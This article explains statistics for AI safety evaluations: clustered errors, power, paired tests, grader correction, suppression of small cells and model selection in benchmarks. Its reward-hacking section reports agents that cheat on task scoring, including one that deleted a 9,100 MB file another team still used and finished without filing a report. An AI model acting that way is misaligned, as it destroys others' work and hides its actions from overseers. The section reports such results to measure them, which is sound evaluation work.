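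Clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, fall to zero when there are no violations, even though the violation rate is still uncertain. If all 250 runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 1.2% if the runs are independent and 11.3% if each scenario counts only once. Testers cannot tell from the results which is closer to the truth, because they cannot estimate ρ when every run has the same outcome. A cautious tester would report the bound based on scenarios.

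### Gray Swan's reward-hacking scores

The AI security firm Gray Swan launched a public record of safety results in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

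Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol has 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would have had 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The scores of 1.1% and 4.1% are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios presumably have several variants.

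Because each score is an average over 25 scenarios, very different patterns of behaviour can produce the same number. Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in one in five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of the runs of every scenario. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0%, almost the same as Opus 5.5.

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but not the confidence level or method. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, as expected from roughly 140 independent runs. If nearly all the cheating had come from one scenario, a standard error clustered by scenario would be about 4 points, and the interval would reach about 12%. So either Opus 5.5 cheated in several scenarios, or the interval covers only the variation between runs of these particular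 scenarios.

This uncertainty is too small to explain the largest gaps on the tracker. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Even if those runs were equivalent to only 25 independent observations, the margin of error would be about 19 points, and Gemini would still be far above Astra and Opus 5.5. The 0.3-point gap between Astra and Sol is much weaker evidence of a real difference. It could arise if Sol's cheating rate were 7.5 percentage points higher in one scenario and the two models behaved identically in the rest.

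How far Astra's score applies to new situations depends mostly on the number of scenarios. Its average of 0.8% across the 25 scenarios means that it cheated in at most about 21% of the runs of any one scenario. But if those scenarios were a random sample of a wider class, Astra could nearly always cheat in up to 11% of that class. That limit would be 24% if scenarios in the same environment were so alike that only the 11 environments counted. More runs of the same scenarios would not lower either limit.

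Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have such opportunities many times a day. This is a good reason to care about small differences between models, but measuring them will take many more scenarios.

Large samples can be clustered too. The tracker also reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and only 1,179 of the people ever succeeded. The average was about 1,260 attempts per person. If everyone had made the same number and the correlation between one person's attempts were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 13.6, and the attempts would be equivalent to about 420,000 independent ones, which is still plenty for estimating the overall success rate. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 45,000.

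### Performance on these items and on items like them

A score can describe how a model does on the items in a test or on the wider class of items they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST published as AI 800-3. The two often have nearly the same estimate but need different intervals.

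For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the model answering differently on different runs. A tester could reduce it almost to zero by running each item enough times. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the test includes only a sample of possible items, and only adding items can reduce that uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions outside it.

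A company whose agents perform the same 25 tasks every day may only need to know the error rate on those tasks. But a claim about the risk of releasing a model to the public almost always concerns generalized accuracy, since users will write prompts that no tester thought of.

Publishers often leave unclear whether their error bars describe benchmark accuracy or accuracy on new problems. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes Anthropic's label for its bootstrap error bars, "bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, the label means that Anthropic resampled the runs of each problem and kept the set of problems fixed. The bars would then describe benchmark accuracy and would probably be too short for accuracy on new problems.

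Neither kind of interval accounts for differences between tests. On CheatBench, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's test of cheating by agents, Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. That is well above the interval of 1.2% to 7.8% on Gray Swan's test. Both results could be right, because the two organisations wrote different tasks and may count different behaviour as cheating. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, but four OpenAI models had lower rates than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. A buyer who wants to know how often a model will cheat at work should probably look at several tests and treat the spread between their results as part of the uncertainty.

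To separate the sources of variation, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the probability p that model j answers item i correctly on one run follows the equation:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = aⱼ + bᵢ

Here aⱼ is the model's general ability and bᵢ is the item's easiness. The left-hand side is in log-odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each model's ability as a fixed number but treats the easiness values as random draws from a normal distribution. The spread of that distribution measures variation between items. Variation within an item is the random variation between runs that remains once p is known. Because all the tested models contribute to the estimates of easiness, the method can give narrower intervals than separate averages.

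Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' performance on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to another. The analysis also estimated how hard each question was for the models. On a graduate-level science test, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty ratings.

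For safety tests, the split between the two kinds of variation matters in itself. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer in 10% of runs on every prompt, and another always gives one on 10% of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have a violation rate of 10%. An attacker who sends the first model any prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Resending a prompt to the second model doesn't change the result, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it every time, and a developer can use the same prompt to reproduce the failure and fix it.

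The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for example that item difficulties follow a normal distribution. Keller and colleagues recommend checking these assumptions, which requires data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* notes that such statistical models are hard to fit to small samples. With 25 scenarios and almost no violations, the estimated spread between scenarios would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The method suits a large comparison of many AI models better than a developer's test of a single model on a few dozen tasks.

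### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same prompts, they tend to fail on the same ones. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the models on each item instead of comparing their overall scores. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the comparison is more precise when the models' failures overlap more.

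Suppose models A and B each answer 500 prompts once, and A has 25 violations (5%) while B has 15 (3%). If we treat the results as two separate samples, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.24 points and a 95% interval from −0.4 to 4.4 points. Because that interval includes zero, the data would be compatible with no difference between the models.

Now suppose that both models failed on 12 of the prompts. That leaves 13 on which only A failed and 3 on which only B failed. The other 484 prompts do not favour either model, so the standard test for this kind of comparison, McNemar's test, ignores them. If A and B were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of the remaining 16. A coin tossed 16 times splits 13 to 3 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that B is safer.

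A reader who sees only the totals of 25 and 15 cannot do this calculation. If the two models never failed on the same prompt, a split at least as uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If B failed only where A also failed, it would occur 0.2% of the time. A developer could make the calculation possible by also publishing the number of prompts on which both models failed.

For a paired difference on a small test, the best interval comes from a method by the statisticians Bonett and Price, which few AI researchers use. The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* favoured this method, which had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method for paired data from Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster. It adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements and two to the number of items, so the interval keeps some width even when the models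 agree on every item. In the example, the interval for the difference is 0.3 to 3.6 points.

Bootstrap intervals, already too narrow for single scores, also performed poorly here. On paired pass-or-fail data, no version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage even with 100 items, so the method also fails on a 50-item test. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, worked for continuous scores and five-point ratings, but its intervals were wider than necessary as the tests grew. The paper advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, which include most of the dangerous-capability tests in developers' reports.

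Repeated runs are more useful for comparing models than for estimating one model's rate. In a comparison, differences in question difficulty that affect both models equally cancel out, so chance variation between runs, which averaging reduces, makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also suggests using the model's next-word probabilities where possible. On a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. This does not work for a long conversation or an agent's task, where the grader must judge a whole sequence of actions.

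### How many prompts a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, a tester can calculate its power, which is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size. Suppose that two models have true violation rates of 5% and 3%, and that each answers n independent prompts, with no pairing. The standard error of the difference is √((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97)/n). For a test at the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

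n = 2.80² × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

Each model therefore has to answer about 1,500 independent prompts. With 500 prompts each, the power is about 37%, so the comparison would miss the difference more often than not. Even with the 1,000 prompts that AILuminate uses for each hazard category, the power would be only about 63%.

Pairing can greatly reduce the required sample size. If the two models disagreed as often as A and B do in the invented example, about 620 shared prompts would be enough. Repeating each scenario increases the total number of runs needed. With 10 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, an unpaired comparison would need 8,250 runs per model, spread over 825 scenarios.

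Weak tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 100 prompts per model, the smallest gap that would be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, is six violations against none, which is three times the true difference of two percentage points. Anyone who reported only significant results from such tests would consistently overstate how much safer one model was.

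These calculations have been standard in other fields for decades, but AI researchers often skip them. Card and colleagues found in a 2020 paper that a typical machine-translation test of 2,000 sentences had only about 75% power to detect a one-point difference on a common quality score, according to Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers in a survey that Arawjo cites included any statistical tests.

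Ranking many models also involves many comparisons, some of which can appear significant by chance. The 20 models on Gray Swan's reward-hacking list form 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally honest, tests at the 5% level would still find about nine or ten significant differences. Testers can correct for this by using wider intervals for each pair, but this makes real differences harder to detect.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows how unreliable comparisons on small samples can be. In one example with real data, a small model sorted 120 customer-support tickets using eight different prompts. The analysis then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random and treated them as the whole test. In 43% of draws, the prompt with the highest score was not the best one. With corrected bootstrap intervals, at least one of the 28 pairwise comparisons missed the true difference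 in about 90% of draws. With Bonett-Price intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of draws, but they also showed that 20 tickets were too few for the decision, because they could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%.

### Errors by the grader

As with AILuminate, an AI grader's mistakes can shift a score. They also add uncertainty, because the grader's exact error rate is unknown. Testers can estimate the error by having people label a random sample of the responses. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's average over all responses by adding the average difference in the sample (human label minus AI label).

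Suppose a grader flags 100 of 2,000 independent responses, or 5%, as unsafe. People label a random sample of 400 of these responses and find six false alarms and two missed violations. The grader's count in the sample is therefore four too high, or one percentage point, which makes the corrected violation rate 4%. Treating the grader as perfect would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 points because the size of the correction is uncertain. Using only the 400 human labels would give a standard error of about 1.0 points.

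Effective sample size is a useful measure here too. For N responses with AI labels, of which n also have human labels, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives this formula:

effective size = n / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) )

In this formula ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels, and the method gives the AI labels more weight when they are more accurate. In the example ρ² is about 0.6, so the 400 human labels are worth about 770. Even if the AI grader scored an unlimited number of responses, the human labels would be worth only about 1,000. The paper recommends using an AI grader only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a grader too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2.

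The correction is still needed when an AI grader agrees closely with people. In the paper's simulations on five-point ratings, uncorrected AI scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because an accurate grader has little random noise, so even a small consistent bias towards one model looks like a real difference. For pass-or-fail labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased grader with an agreement score of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time.

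One demonstration uses synthetic data to compare two versions of an AI tool's feedback on 60 practice job interviews. The grader was biased towards longer text, and the new version's feedback was shorter. The grader's scores put the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After a correction based on 15 human-labelled items per version, the new version was 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. A similar bias could affect a safety comparison. If a grader tended to misclassify detailed safety advice as harmful help, it would give lower scores to a model that explained its refusals at length.

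The correction requires testers to choose the human-labelled responses at random and keep them separate from any data they used to tune the grader. The paper recommends at least 30 human labels per model. That is probably too few for safety tests. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 will contain none about 74% of the time, and the testers would then learn almost nothing about how often the grader misses harmful responses. They would need a much larger sample, or one that includes more of the responses most likely to be harmful and gives each of those less weight in the estimate.

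## Minimum counts, hidden cells and warning flags

A publisher whose result rests on very few observations can print it, print it with a warning or leave it out. Under a minimum-count rule, the publisher shows, ranks or interprets a result only if it rests on at least a set number of observations. A cell is suppressed if the publisher ran the test but withholds the value, and flagged if the publisher prints the value with a warning that it is unreliable.

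In the invented table, a minimum of 30 prompts per category removes category F, where the model gave harmful answers to 12 of 20 prompts. This lowers the overall violation rate from 5% to 3.1%. Some publishers might instead average the six category rates without weighting them by size. That average would fall further, from about 12.5% to 3%, because F counts for a sixth of it but has only a thirtieth of the prompts.

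### What the minimum counts

A minimum can apply to the number of items, valid responses or observed failures, or to precision, and the choice determines which cells are hidden. The following table applies several rules to the same invented data. The interval widths come from the Clopper-Pearson method.

| Rule for showing a category | Categories shown | Violation rate across them |
|---|---|---|
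| No rule | A to F | 5.0% |
| At least 30 prompts | A to E | 3.1% |
| At least 100 prompts | A, B, C | 3.3% |
| At least 5 violations | B, C, F | 8.5% |
| At least 10 violations | F | 60% |
| 95% interval at most 8 points wide | A, B, E | 2.5% |

A minimum number of responses is a weaker requirement than a minimum number of prompts, because the tester could run F's 20 prompts twice and meet a minimum of 30 with 40 responses, without writing any new prompts.

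Publishing a score only when a cell has a minimum number of violations hides the safest cells. With a minimum of five, categories A, D and E are hidden and the model looks worse than it is. A model that never gave a harmful answer would have an empty row, just like an untested model. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, a tester would need about 10,000 prompts to expect ten violations.

The statistical reason for such floors is that a rate based on few violations has a large relative standard error. This is the standard error divided by the rate, or √((1 − p)/(np)) for a rate p measured over n trials. When p is small, it is close to one divided by the square root of the number of violations, so ten violations give a relative error of about 32% and 100 give about 10%. That matters to someone who wants to know whether a rate is 0.1% or 0.2%, but a buyer who only wants to know that the rate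 is below 1% can learn it from a large test with no violations.

The exact floor also matters, because a floor of 20 prompts keeps category F and a floor of 21 removes it. Anyone who sets the floor after seeing the results can therefore choose which headline rate to report, even if the number looks like a routine technical decision.

### A rule from health statistics

Statistical agencies have used such rules for much longer than AI testers have. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the rule that this US agency (NCHS) applies to percentages in its reports. NCHS suppresses a percentage if the sample has fewer than 30 people or if the effective sample size is below 30. The second condition stops a survey from passing just because it has many closely related answers. In the earlier example of 250 runs of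 25 scenarios, a correlation of 0.9 between runs of the same scenario would give an effective size of 27, so the result would fail.

If the sample is large enough, the agency calculates a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. It suppresses the percentage if the interval is 30 or more percentage points wide, and normally prints it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide. Between those limits, it divides the interval's width by the percentage and suppresses the percentage if this ratio is above 130%. If a percentage of zero passes the other tests, an official decides whether to print it.

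This rule would leave only category A in the invented table. Category B has a violation rate of 4% and an interval 7.0 points wide, which is about 176% of the rate. The relative widths for C and D are higher still. E has an interval 7.1 points wide, but its relative width is undefined because its rate is zero. F fails on both sample size and interval width.

The outcome changes if the developer publishes the percentage of safe responses. Category B is then 96% safe, and its interval is still 7.0 points wide, but that is only about 7% of 96%. Categories A to D would all appear, E would go to the official, and F would still be missing. According to NCHS's *Statistical reliability of estimates*, the agency replaces an unreliable percentage with an asterisk, and adds a double asterisk to a printed percentage if the opposite percentage is unreliable. A reader can still subtract 96% from 100%,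 but knows to be careful with the result.

At low violation rates, the 130% limit on relative interval width works much like a minimum number of violations, because the relative width depends almost entirely on that number. A cell needs about 11 violations to meet the limit. However, the agency's rule exempts narrow intervals, so it would allow a result of one violation in 1,000 prompts, which has an interval about 0.6 percentage points wide.

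NCHS's *Presentation of Estimations*, an older guideline for one of the agency's surveys, relies more on flags. It withholds estimates based on fewer than 30 records. It prints those based on 30 to 59 records, or with a relative standard error of at least 30%, but warns readers not to assume that they are reliable. In the invented table, it would print A to E with a warning on each and withhold only F. Even so, Parker (2022), in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, reported that the 2017 standard generally led the agency to present more estimates than its earlier criteria did.

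Neither version would allow F to be printed, although even the low end of its interval is above 36%. Both rules test only whether an estimate is precise, so they can hide an imprecise estimate that is already bad enough to act on.

### Why a cell is empty

Publishers may withhold a value because it is unreliable, to protect people's privacy, or to keep hazardous details from spreading. A value may also be missing because a run failed, and a whole row may be missing because the model's maker asked for it to be left out. Each reason calls for a different treatment, so readers need to know which one applies.

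Privacy rules often use count thresholds that look like reliability thresholds. Washington State Department of Health's *DOH Data Presentation for the Public* generally calls for suppressing or combining counts from 1 to 9. It allows a count of zero to be shown, with an interval from 0 to 3/n (the rule of three). This rule would show only E and F in the invented table, the safest and most dangerous categories. ATHN, a US health network, conceals counts of five or fewer, including zero.

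Hiding a zero makes sense when the observations are people. When Anthropic reported that none of four researchers thought Claude Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague, anyone who knew who the four were also learned how each had answered. A trial with eight participants per group could raise the same privacy concern. But privacy is not a concern for a list of prompts written by testers, so a developer could not reasonably cite it to justify hiding category F.

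Publishers that want to protect privacy also have to stop readers from working out the hidden value. Suppose a table omits category F but prints the total of 30 violations in 600 prompts. The other five categories have 18 violations in 580 prompts, so F must have 12 in 20. Rounding the total to 5% provides little protection, because 5% could stand for roughly 27 to 33 violations. F would then have between 9 and 15, which still clearly makes it the worst category.

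One remedy is to hide a second cell. If E and F are both missing, subtraction gives only their combined result of 12 violations in 70 prompts. Another remedy is to merge categories, but the violation rate then depends on which categories are merged. Merging F with E gives 17%, while merging it with A gives 7%.

A publisher that suppresses a small cell only because it is unreliable does not need to stop readers from working out its count by subtracting the other cells from the total. Subtraction gives them the same count that a fuller table would have printed. Removing the cell's responses from the total is harmful, because then nobody can recover the count. The publisher should therefore keep those responses in the total and state how many there are.

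A short note is usually enough to explain a failed run. Parker and colleagues require a footnote giving the reason whenever the agency flags or suppresses an estimate. Different symbols can also help. *MCHB Data Suppression and Display Criteria* (2019), from the National Maternal and Child Health Data Resource Initiative, uses a dash for samples under 30 and shading for estimates that are shown but imprecise. A footnote or distinct symbols would be clearer than OpenAI's unexplained dash for GPT-5.5.

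### Missing and invalid responses

Models sometimes return nothing, reach their length limit or answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. The tester can leave these responses out, count them as failures or count them as successes. If N prompts produce v violations and m unusable responses, the violation rate could be anything from v/N to (v + m)/N. With 200 prompts, four violations and ten unusable responses, the rate could be anything from 2% to 7%, and a tester who dropped the ten would publish 2.1%.

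In *AusClinBench*, an accuracy test, the treatment of unreadable replies makes little difference to one model's score. Epstein (2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, both with and without the text of the relevant rule. Without the text, Claude Fable 5 had 111 correct answers out of 135 scored, or 82.2%. Two more of its replies were unreadable. Counting both as wrong would lower its accuracy to 81.0%, and counting both as right would raise it to 82.5%. That range is 1.5 points, while the confidence interval around the score is about 13 points wide.

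Epstein left two other models out altogether. The provider rejected every call to Gemma 4 31B, and 67 of 284 replies from Qwen 3.8 27B were empty. Qwen's accuracy could have varied by up to 24 points depending on how the test treated the empty replies. Leaving Qwen out and stating the reason was better than printing a score for only the questions it answered.

How a tester counts a missing response should depend on why it is missing. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions and recorded a status for every response. Replies with no usable answer and replies that reached the output limit both counted as wrong, but Lee reported them separately because the limit was part of the test's design. Lee retried up to three times after network and server errors. If the retries failed, Lee excluded the response and showed the score with and without excluded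 responses in the denominator. Only three of 8,232 responses ended up without a score.

For a safety test, counting unusable responses as wrong is harder to justify. An empty reply harms nobody, but it does not show that the model would have refused. A reply that stopped at the output limit may have been about to give dangerous instructions. A reply blocked by a safety filter should count as safe in a test of the whole product and as missing in a test of the model alone. A table that gives separate counts of empty, cut-off and blocked replies lets readers apply whichever rule fits their purpose.

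Responses can also be valid but hard to grade. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models notice risks while using software tools, with a panel of AI judges labeling each action. Its main results exclude responses that received no majority verdict. These are probably borderline cases, so removing them makes the remaining labels more reliable but could shift the unsafe rate in either direction. Reporting the number removed for each model would show how large the shift could be.

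### Exclusions that readers can check

Two AI studies from 2026 excluded cells from their main results but gave readers enough information to examine the decision. Both involve the same problem of what to do with weak cells, though neither measures how often models give harmful answers.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimates how much a refusal discourages people from continuing a conversation, using chat logs in which the same model refused some requests and answered very similar ones. It covers 15 models and 19 cells, because some models appear in two sets of logs. To enter the main panel, a cell needed at least 500 refused conversations, an effective sample size of at least 100 after weighting, and a 95% interval no more than 12 percentage points wide. Thirteen cells passed, and an appendix lists all 19, with the limit each excluded cell failed.

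In the full list, five of the six excluded cells had too few refusals. One of them, for GPT-4.1-mini, had only 178, although its interval was 6.3 points wide, well within the precision limit. The sixth cell, for Llama-2-13b-chat, had 1,608 refusals but an interval 23.2 points wide. This model refused 68% of the risky requests, so it had answered too few requests similar to those it refused. Kireyev points out that the models whose refusals an operator most wants to study may be the hardest to measure.

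The exclusions also removed the two largest estimated effects. In the full list, refusals by Claude-1 and Llama-2-13b-chat each reduced the share of users who continued by about 25 percentage points, while the largest reduction in the main panel was 17.4 points. But when Kireyev dropped the conversations with no good comparison, the excluded estimates fell to about 13 points for Claude-1 and 18 for Llama. The minimum counts hardly affect the overall finding, since refusals reduced continuation by a statistically significant amount in seven of the 13 main cells and nine of all 19.

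The precision limit doesn't account for repeated users, a weakness visible only in the detailed tables. Kireyev applied the limit to intervals that treat every conversation as independent, so that the choice of panel would not depend on how the analysis grouped conversations. But many users appear repeatedly in the logs. After grouping by user, four cells in the main panel have intervals wider than 12 points. The widest, for GPT-3.5-turbo, grows from 4.3 points to about 28, which is wider than the interval that led Kireyev to exclude Llama-2-13b-chat.

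*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI graders change their verdicts when the same instruction is worded differently. It covers 25 graders on four tasks. Each grader received every item in two wordings, and each wording twice. The main score is the grader's agreement across wordings minus its agreement with itself on an identical prompt, so a negative score means that rewording the prompt lowers agreement more than repeating it does.

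This score can make an erratic grader look stable. When rating the coherence of summaries, one DeepSeek grader agreed across wordings 62.8% of the time and with itself 63.0% of the time, a difference of only −0.002. Changing the wording barely lowered agreement because the grader's verdicts already varied so much under the same wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret any cell in which self-agreement is below 0.90. They report the values for the 11 of 98 scored cells that fall short, but mark these cells on the charts and leave them out of the main averages.

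They chose the limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting had reduced self-agreement to 0.864 and hidden the effect they were looking for. They are open about this, and they also point out that the filter uses one of the two numbers that make up the score, so it could bias the result. To check, they report the average scores both ways:

| Task | With the 0.90 limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | −0.158 |
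| Factuality | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Preference | −0.045 | −0.042 |
| Relevance | −0.034 | −0.039 |

The limit of 0.90 makes the largest effect larger and the smallest one smaller, which favours the study's main finding about coherence. But the ranking of the four tasks stays the same, and Bellibatlu and colleagues report that all their pooled conclusions hold with or without the limit, so those conclusions don't depend on 0.90 being the right number.

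The study sets a separate minimum of 100 independent items, a rule added about 70 minutes after the first full set of results was recorded. Two Claude graders fell short of it on the preference task, with 17 and 80 items, because the money for model calls ran out. Their rows give the number of responses collected and are marked as below the minimum. The study also counts refusals separately from unreadable answers. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and gave malformed output another 22.4% of the time, a distinction that a single "missing" figure would have hidden.

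Sometimes it is best to report a tiny cell only as part of a larger group. Epstein included five questions on which the clinical guideline gives no firm instruction. Five answers per model were too few to rank the models usefully, so the study reports only that 115 of the 140 answers across all models gave an instruction anyway. That is good evidence of a common failing on those five questions, but much weaker evidence about how models handle clinical guidelines in general.

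### Fixed counts and precision targets

A fixed minimum is easy to check, but the number of observations needed depends on how much the results vary. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions a test needs to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within two points of the original's. At typical rates of disagreement between the two models, one science test needed 749 questions and a general-knowledge test needed 2,164. A single minimum would be too low for the general-knowledge test or higher than necessary for the science test.

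The alternative is to keep testing until the result is precise enough. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) describes a procedure for evaluating AI programming tools in which the tester chooses a minimum number of runs, a maximum interval width and a spending limit. After the minimum runs, the tester calculates the interval, then adds one run at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. The method uses Wilson intervals for pass/fail results.

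Ortin tried this with two models on 164 programming problems, with a minimum of 30 complete runs and a target width of one percentage point. A small Gemini model reached the target after 30 runs. Qwen2.5-Coder, whose scores varied almost twice as much, needed 67. Stopping at 30 would have left Qwen's interval about 1.5 points wide, while more than half of Gemini's runs would have been unnecessary if it had also run 67 times.

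These intervals describe accuracy on the same 164 benchmark problems. For new problems of the same kind, the margin of error around Gemini's average of 93.35% would be about three points either way, judging by the variation between its runs.

A tester who sets a target only for the interval's width also stops too early when violations are rare. For a 95% Wilson interval no more than 10 points wide, the tester needs 381 responses if half are violations, but only 35 if all are safe. A model with a true violation rate of 2% would produce 35 safe responses in a row about 49% of the time, and the tester would then stop with a perfect score and an upper limit of almost 10%. For a safety claim, a target for the upper limit makes more sense. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below 1% should continue until the upper limit is below 1%, or report that the budget ran out first.

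Repeatedly checking the results and extending the test also raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that a violation rate is below 5%. No violations in 59 prompts would be enough, as would one in 93 or two in 124. Each of these tests is valid if the tester chooses it in advance. But a tester who starts with 59 prompts and extends the test each time it falls short will pass a model with a true rate of exactly 5% about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians can correct for repeated checks only if they know about them. Ortin recommends reporting and assessing the stopping rule together with the interval's coverage.

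Using a power or precision calculation to fix the number of prompts in advance avoids this problem and is easier for outsiders to verify. Precision targets are more useful when each run is expensive and nobody knows beforehand how much the results will vary. Either way, the tester should publish the number of distinct prompts as well as the number of runs.

### Hiding a cell or printing its count

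The main argument for hiding small cells is that readers take them too seriously. Suppose 20 models all have a true violation rate of 10% and each answers 20 prompts in some category. On average, two or three would have no violations, and there is a 59% chance that at least one would have a measured rate of 25% or more. A table sorted by that category would appear to show excellent and terrible models when all were equally safe. Printing intervals would help careful readers, but a company could still advertise its perfect score.

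This is a good reason not to rank models on small cells, but a weaker reason to hide the numbers. Parker and colleagues justify an automatic rule partly on the grounds that many health reports have no room for standard errors or intervals, and that nobody can examine every estimate in a large report individually. When analysts do examine each estimate, the agency lets them print unreliable ones with a warning. An online table of safety results has room for the number of prompts, the number of violations and the interval in every cell.

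Suppression also gives developers an incentive to write too few prompts for categories where they expect bad results. If the minimum is 30, writing 29 keeps the result out of the report. Even when developers don't intend this, a minimum count will tend to remove the most dangerous subjects from the report, because they are often the most expensive to test.

A better rule would treat good and bad results differently, because a small test can reveal a serious problem but cannot show that a model is safe. A report could apply the minimum count only to rankings and claims of low risk, and still print every cell's raw count and include it in the total. Category F would appear as 12 of 20, with a flag for its wide interval, and the overall rate would stay at 5%.

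## Which models are submitted for testing

Even a results table that shows every small cell can mislead readers about the models on the market. A developer can influence which models appear by declining testing, withdrawing a result, testing several versions in private and publishing only the best score, or submitting a version that differs from the one its customers will use. Readers may notice that a model is missing, but the best of several scores, or the score of a special version, looks like any other number in the table.

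### AILuminate's grades and choice of systems

AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark, tests a chatbot with 12,000 hidden single-message prompts. Its top grade requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%. MLCommons also publishes 12,000 practice prompts, chosen so that a system should score about the same on both sets.

Apart from Excellent, the grades are relative. Ghosh and colleagues divide a system's violation rate by the rate of a reference system:

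| Grade | Violation rate compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons bases the reference rate on tested systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two with the fewest violations and uses the higher of their violation rates.

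A system's grade depends on which other systems are submitted. Suppose three small open systems have violation rates of 1%, 1.5% and 3%. The reference rate is 1.5%, so a chatbot with a rate of 2.4% is at 1.6 times the reference and is graded Fair. If the developer of the best small system doesn't submit it, the reference rate rises to 3%. The same chatbot is now at 0.8 times the reference and is graded Good.

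For version 1.0 of its benchmark, MLCommons chose most of the systems itself. It included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because they attracted the most public interest, and Mistral because a French edition was planned. It worked with each vendor to pick one leading model and one cheaper or more accessible model. It added OLMo, an open model from a nonprofit, as a control because it was older and had less safety training. Companies that sponsored the benchmark could choose to be included.

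MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems. Four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, and one, OLMo, Poor, while none is Excellent. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open system, is graded Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. Gemma must therefore have been the best of the small systems, and the reference rate must have come from the runner-up. Without Gemma, the reference rate would have come from the third-best small system, and some other grades might have been higher.

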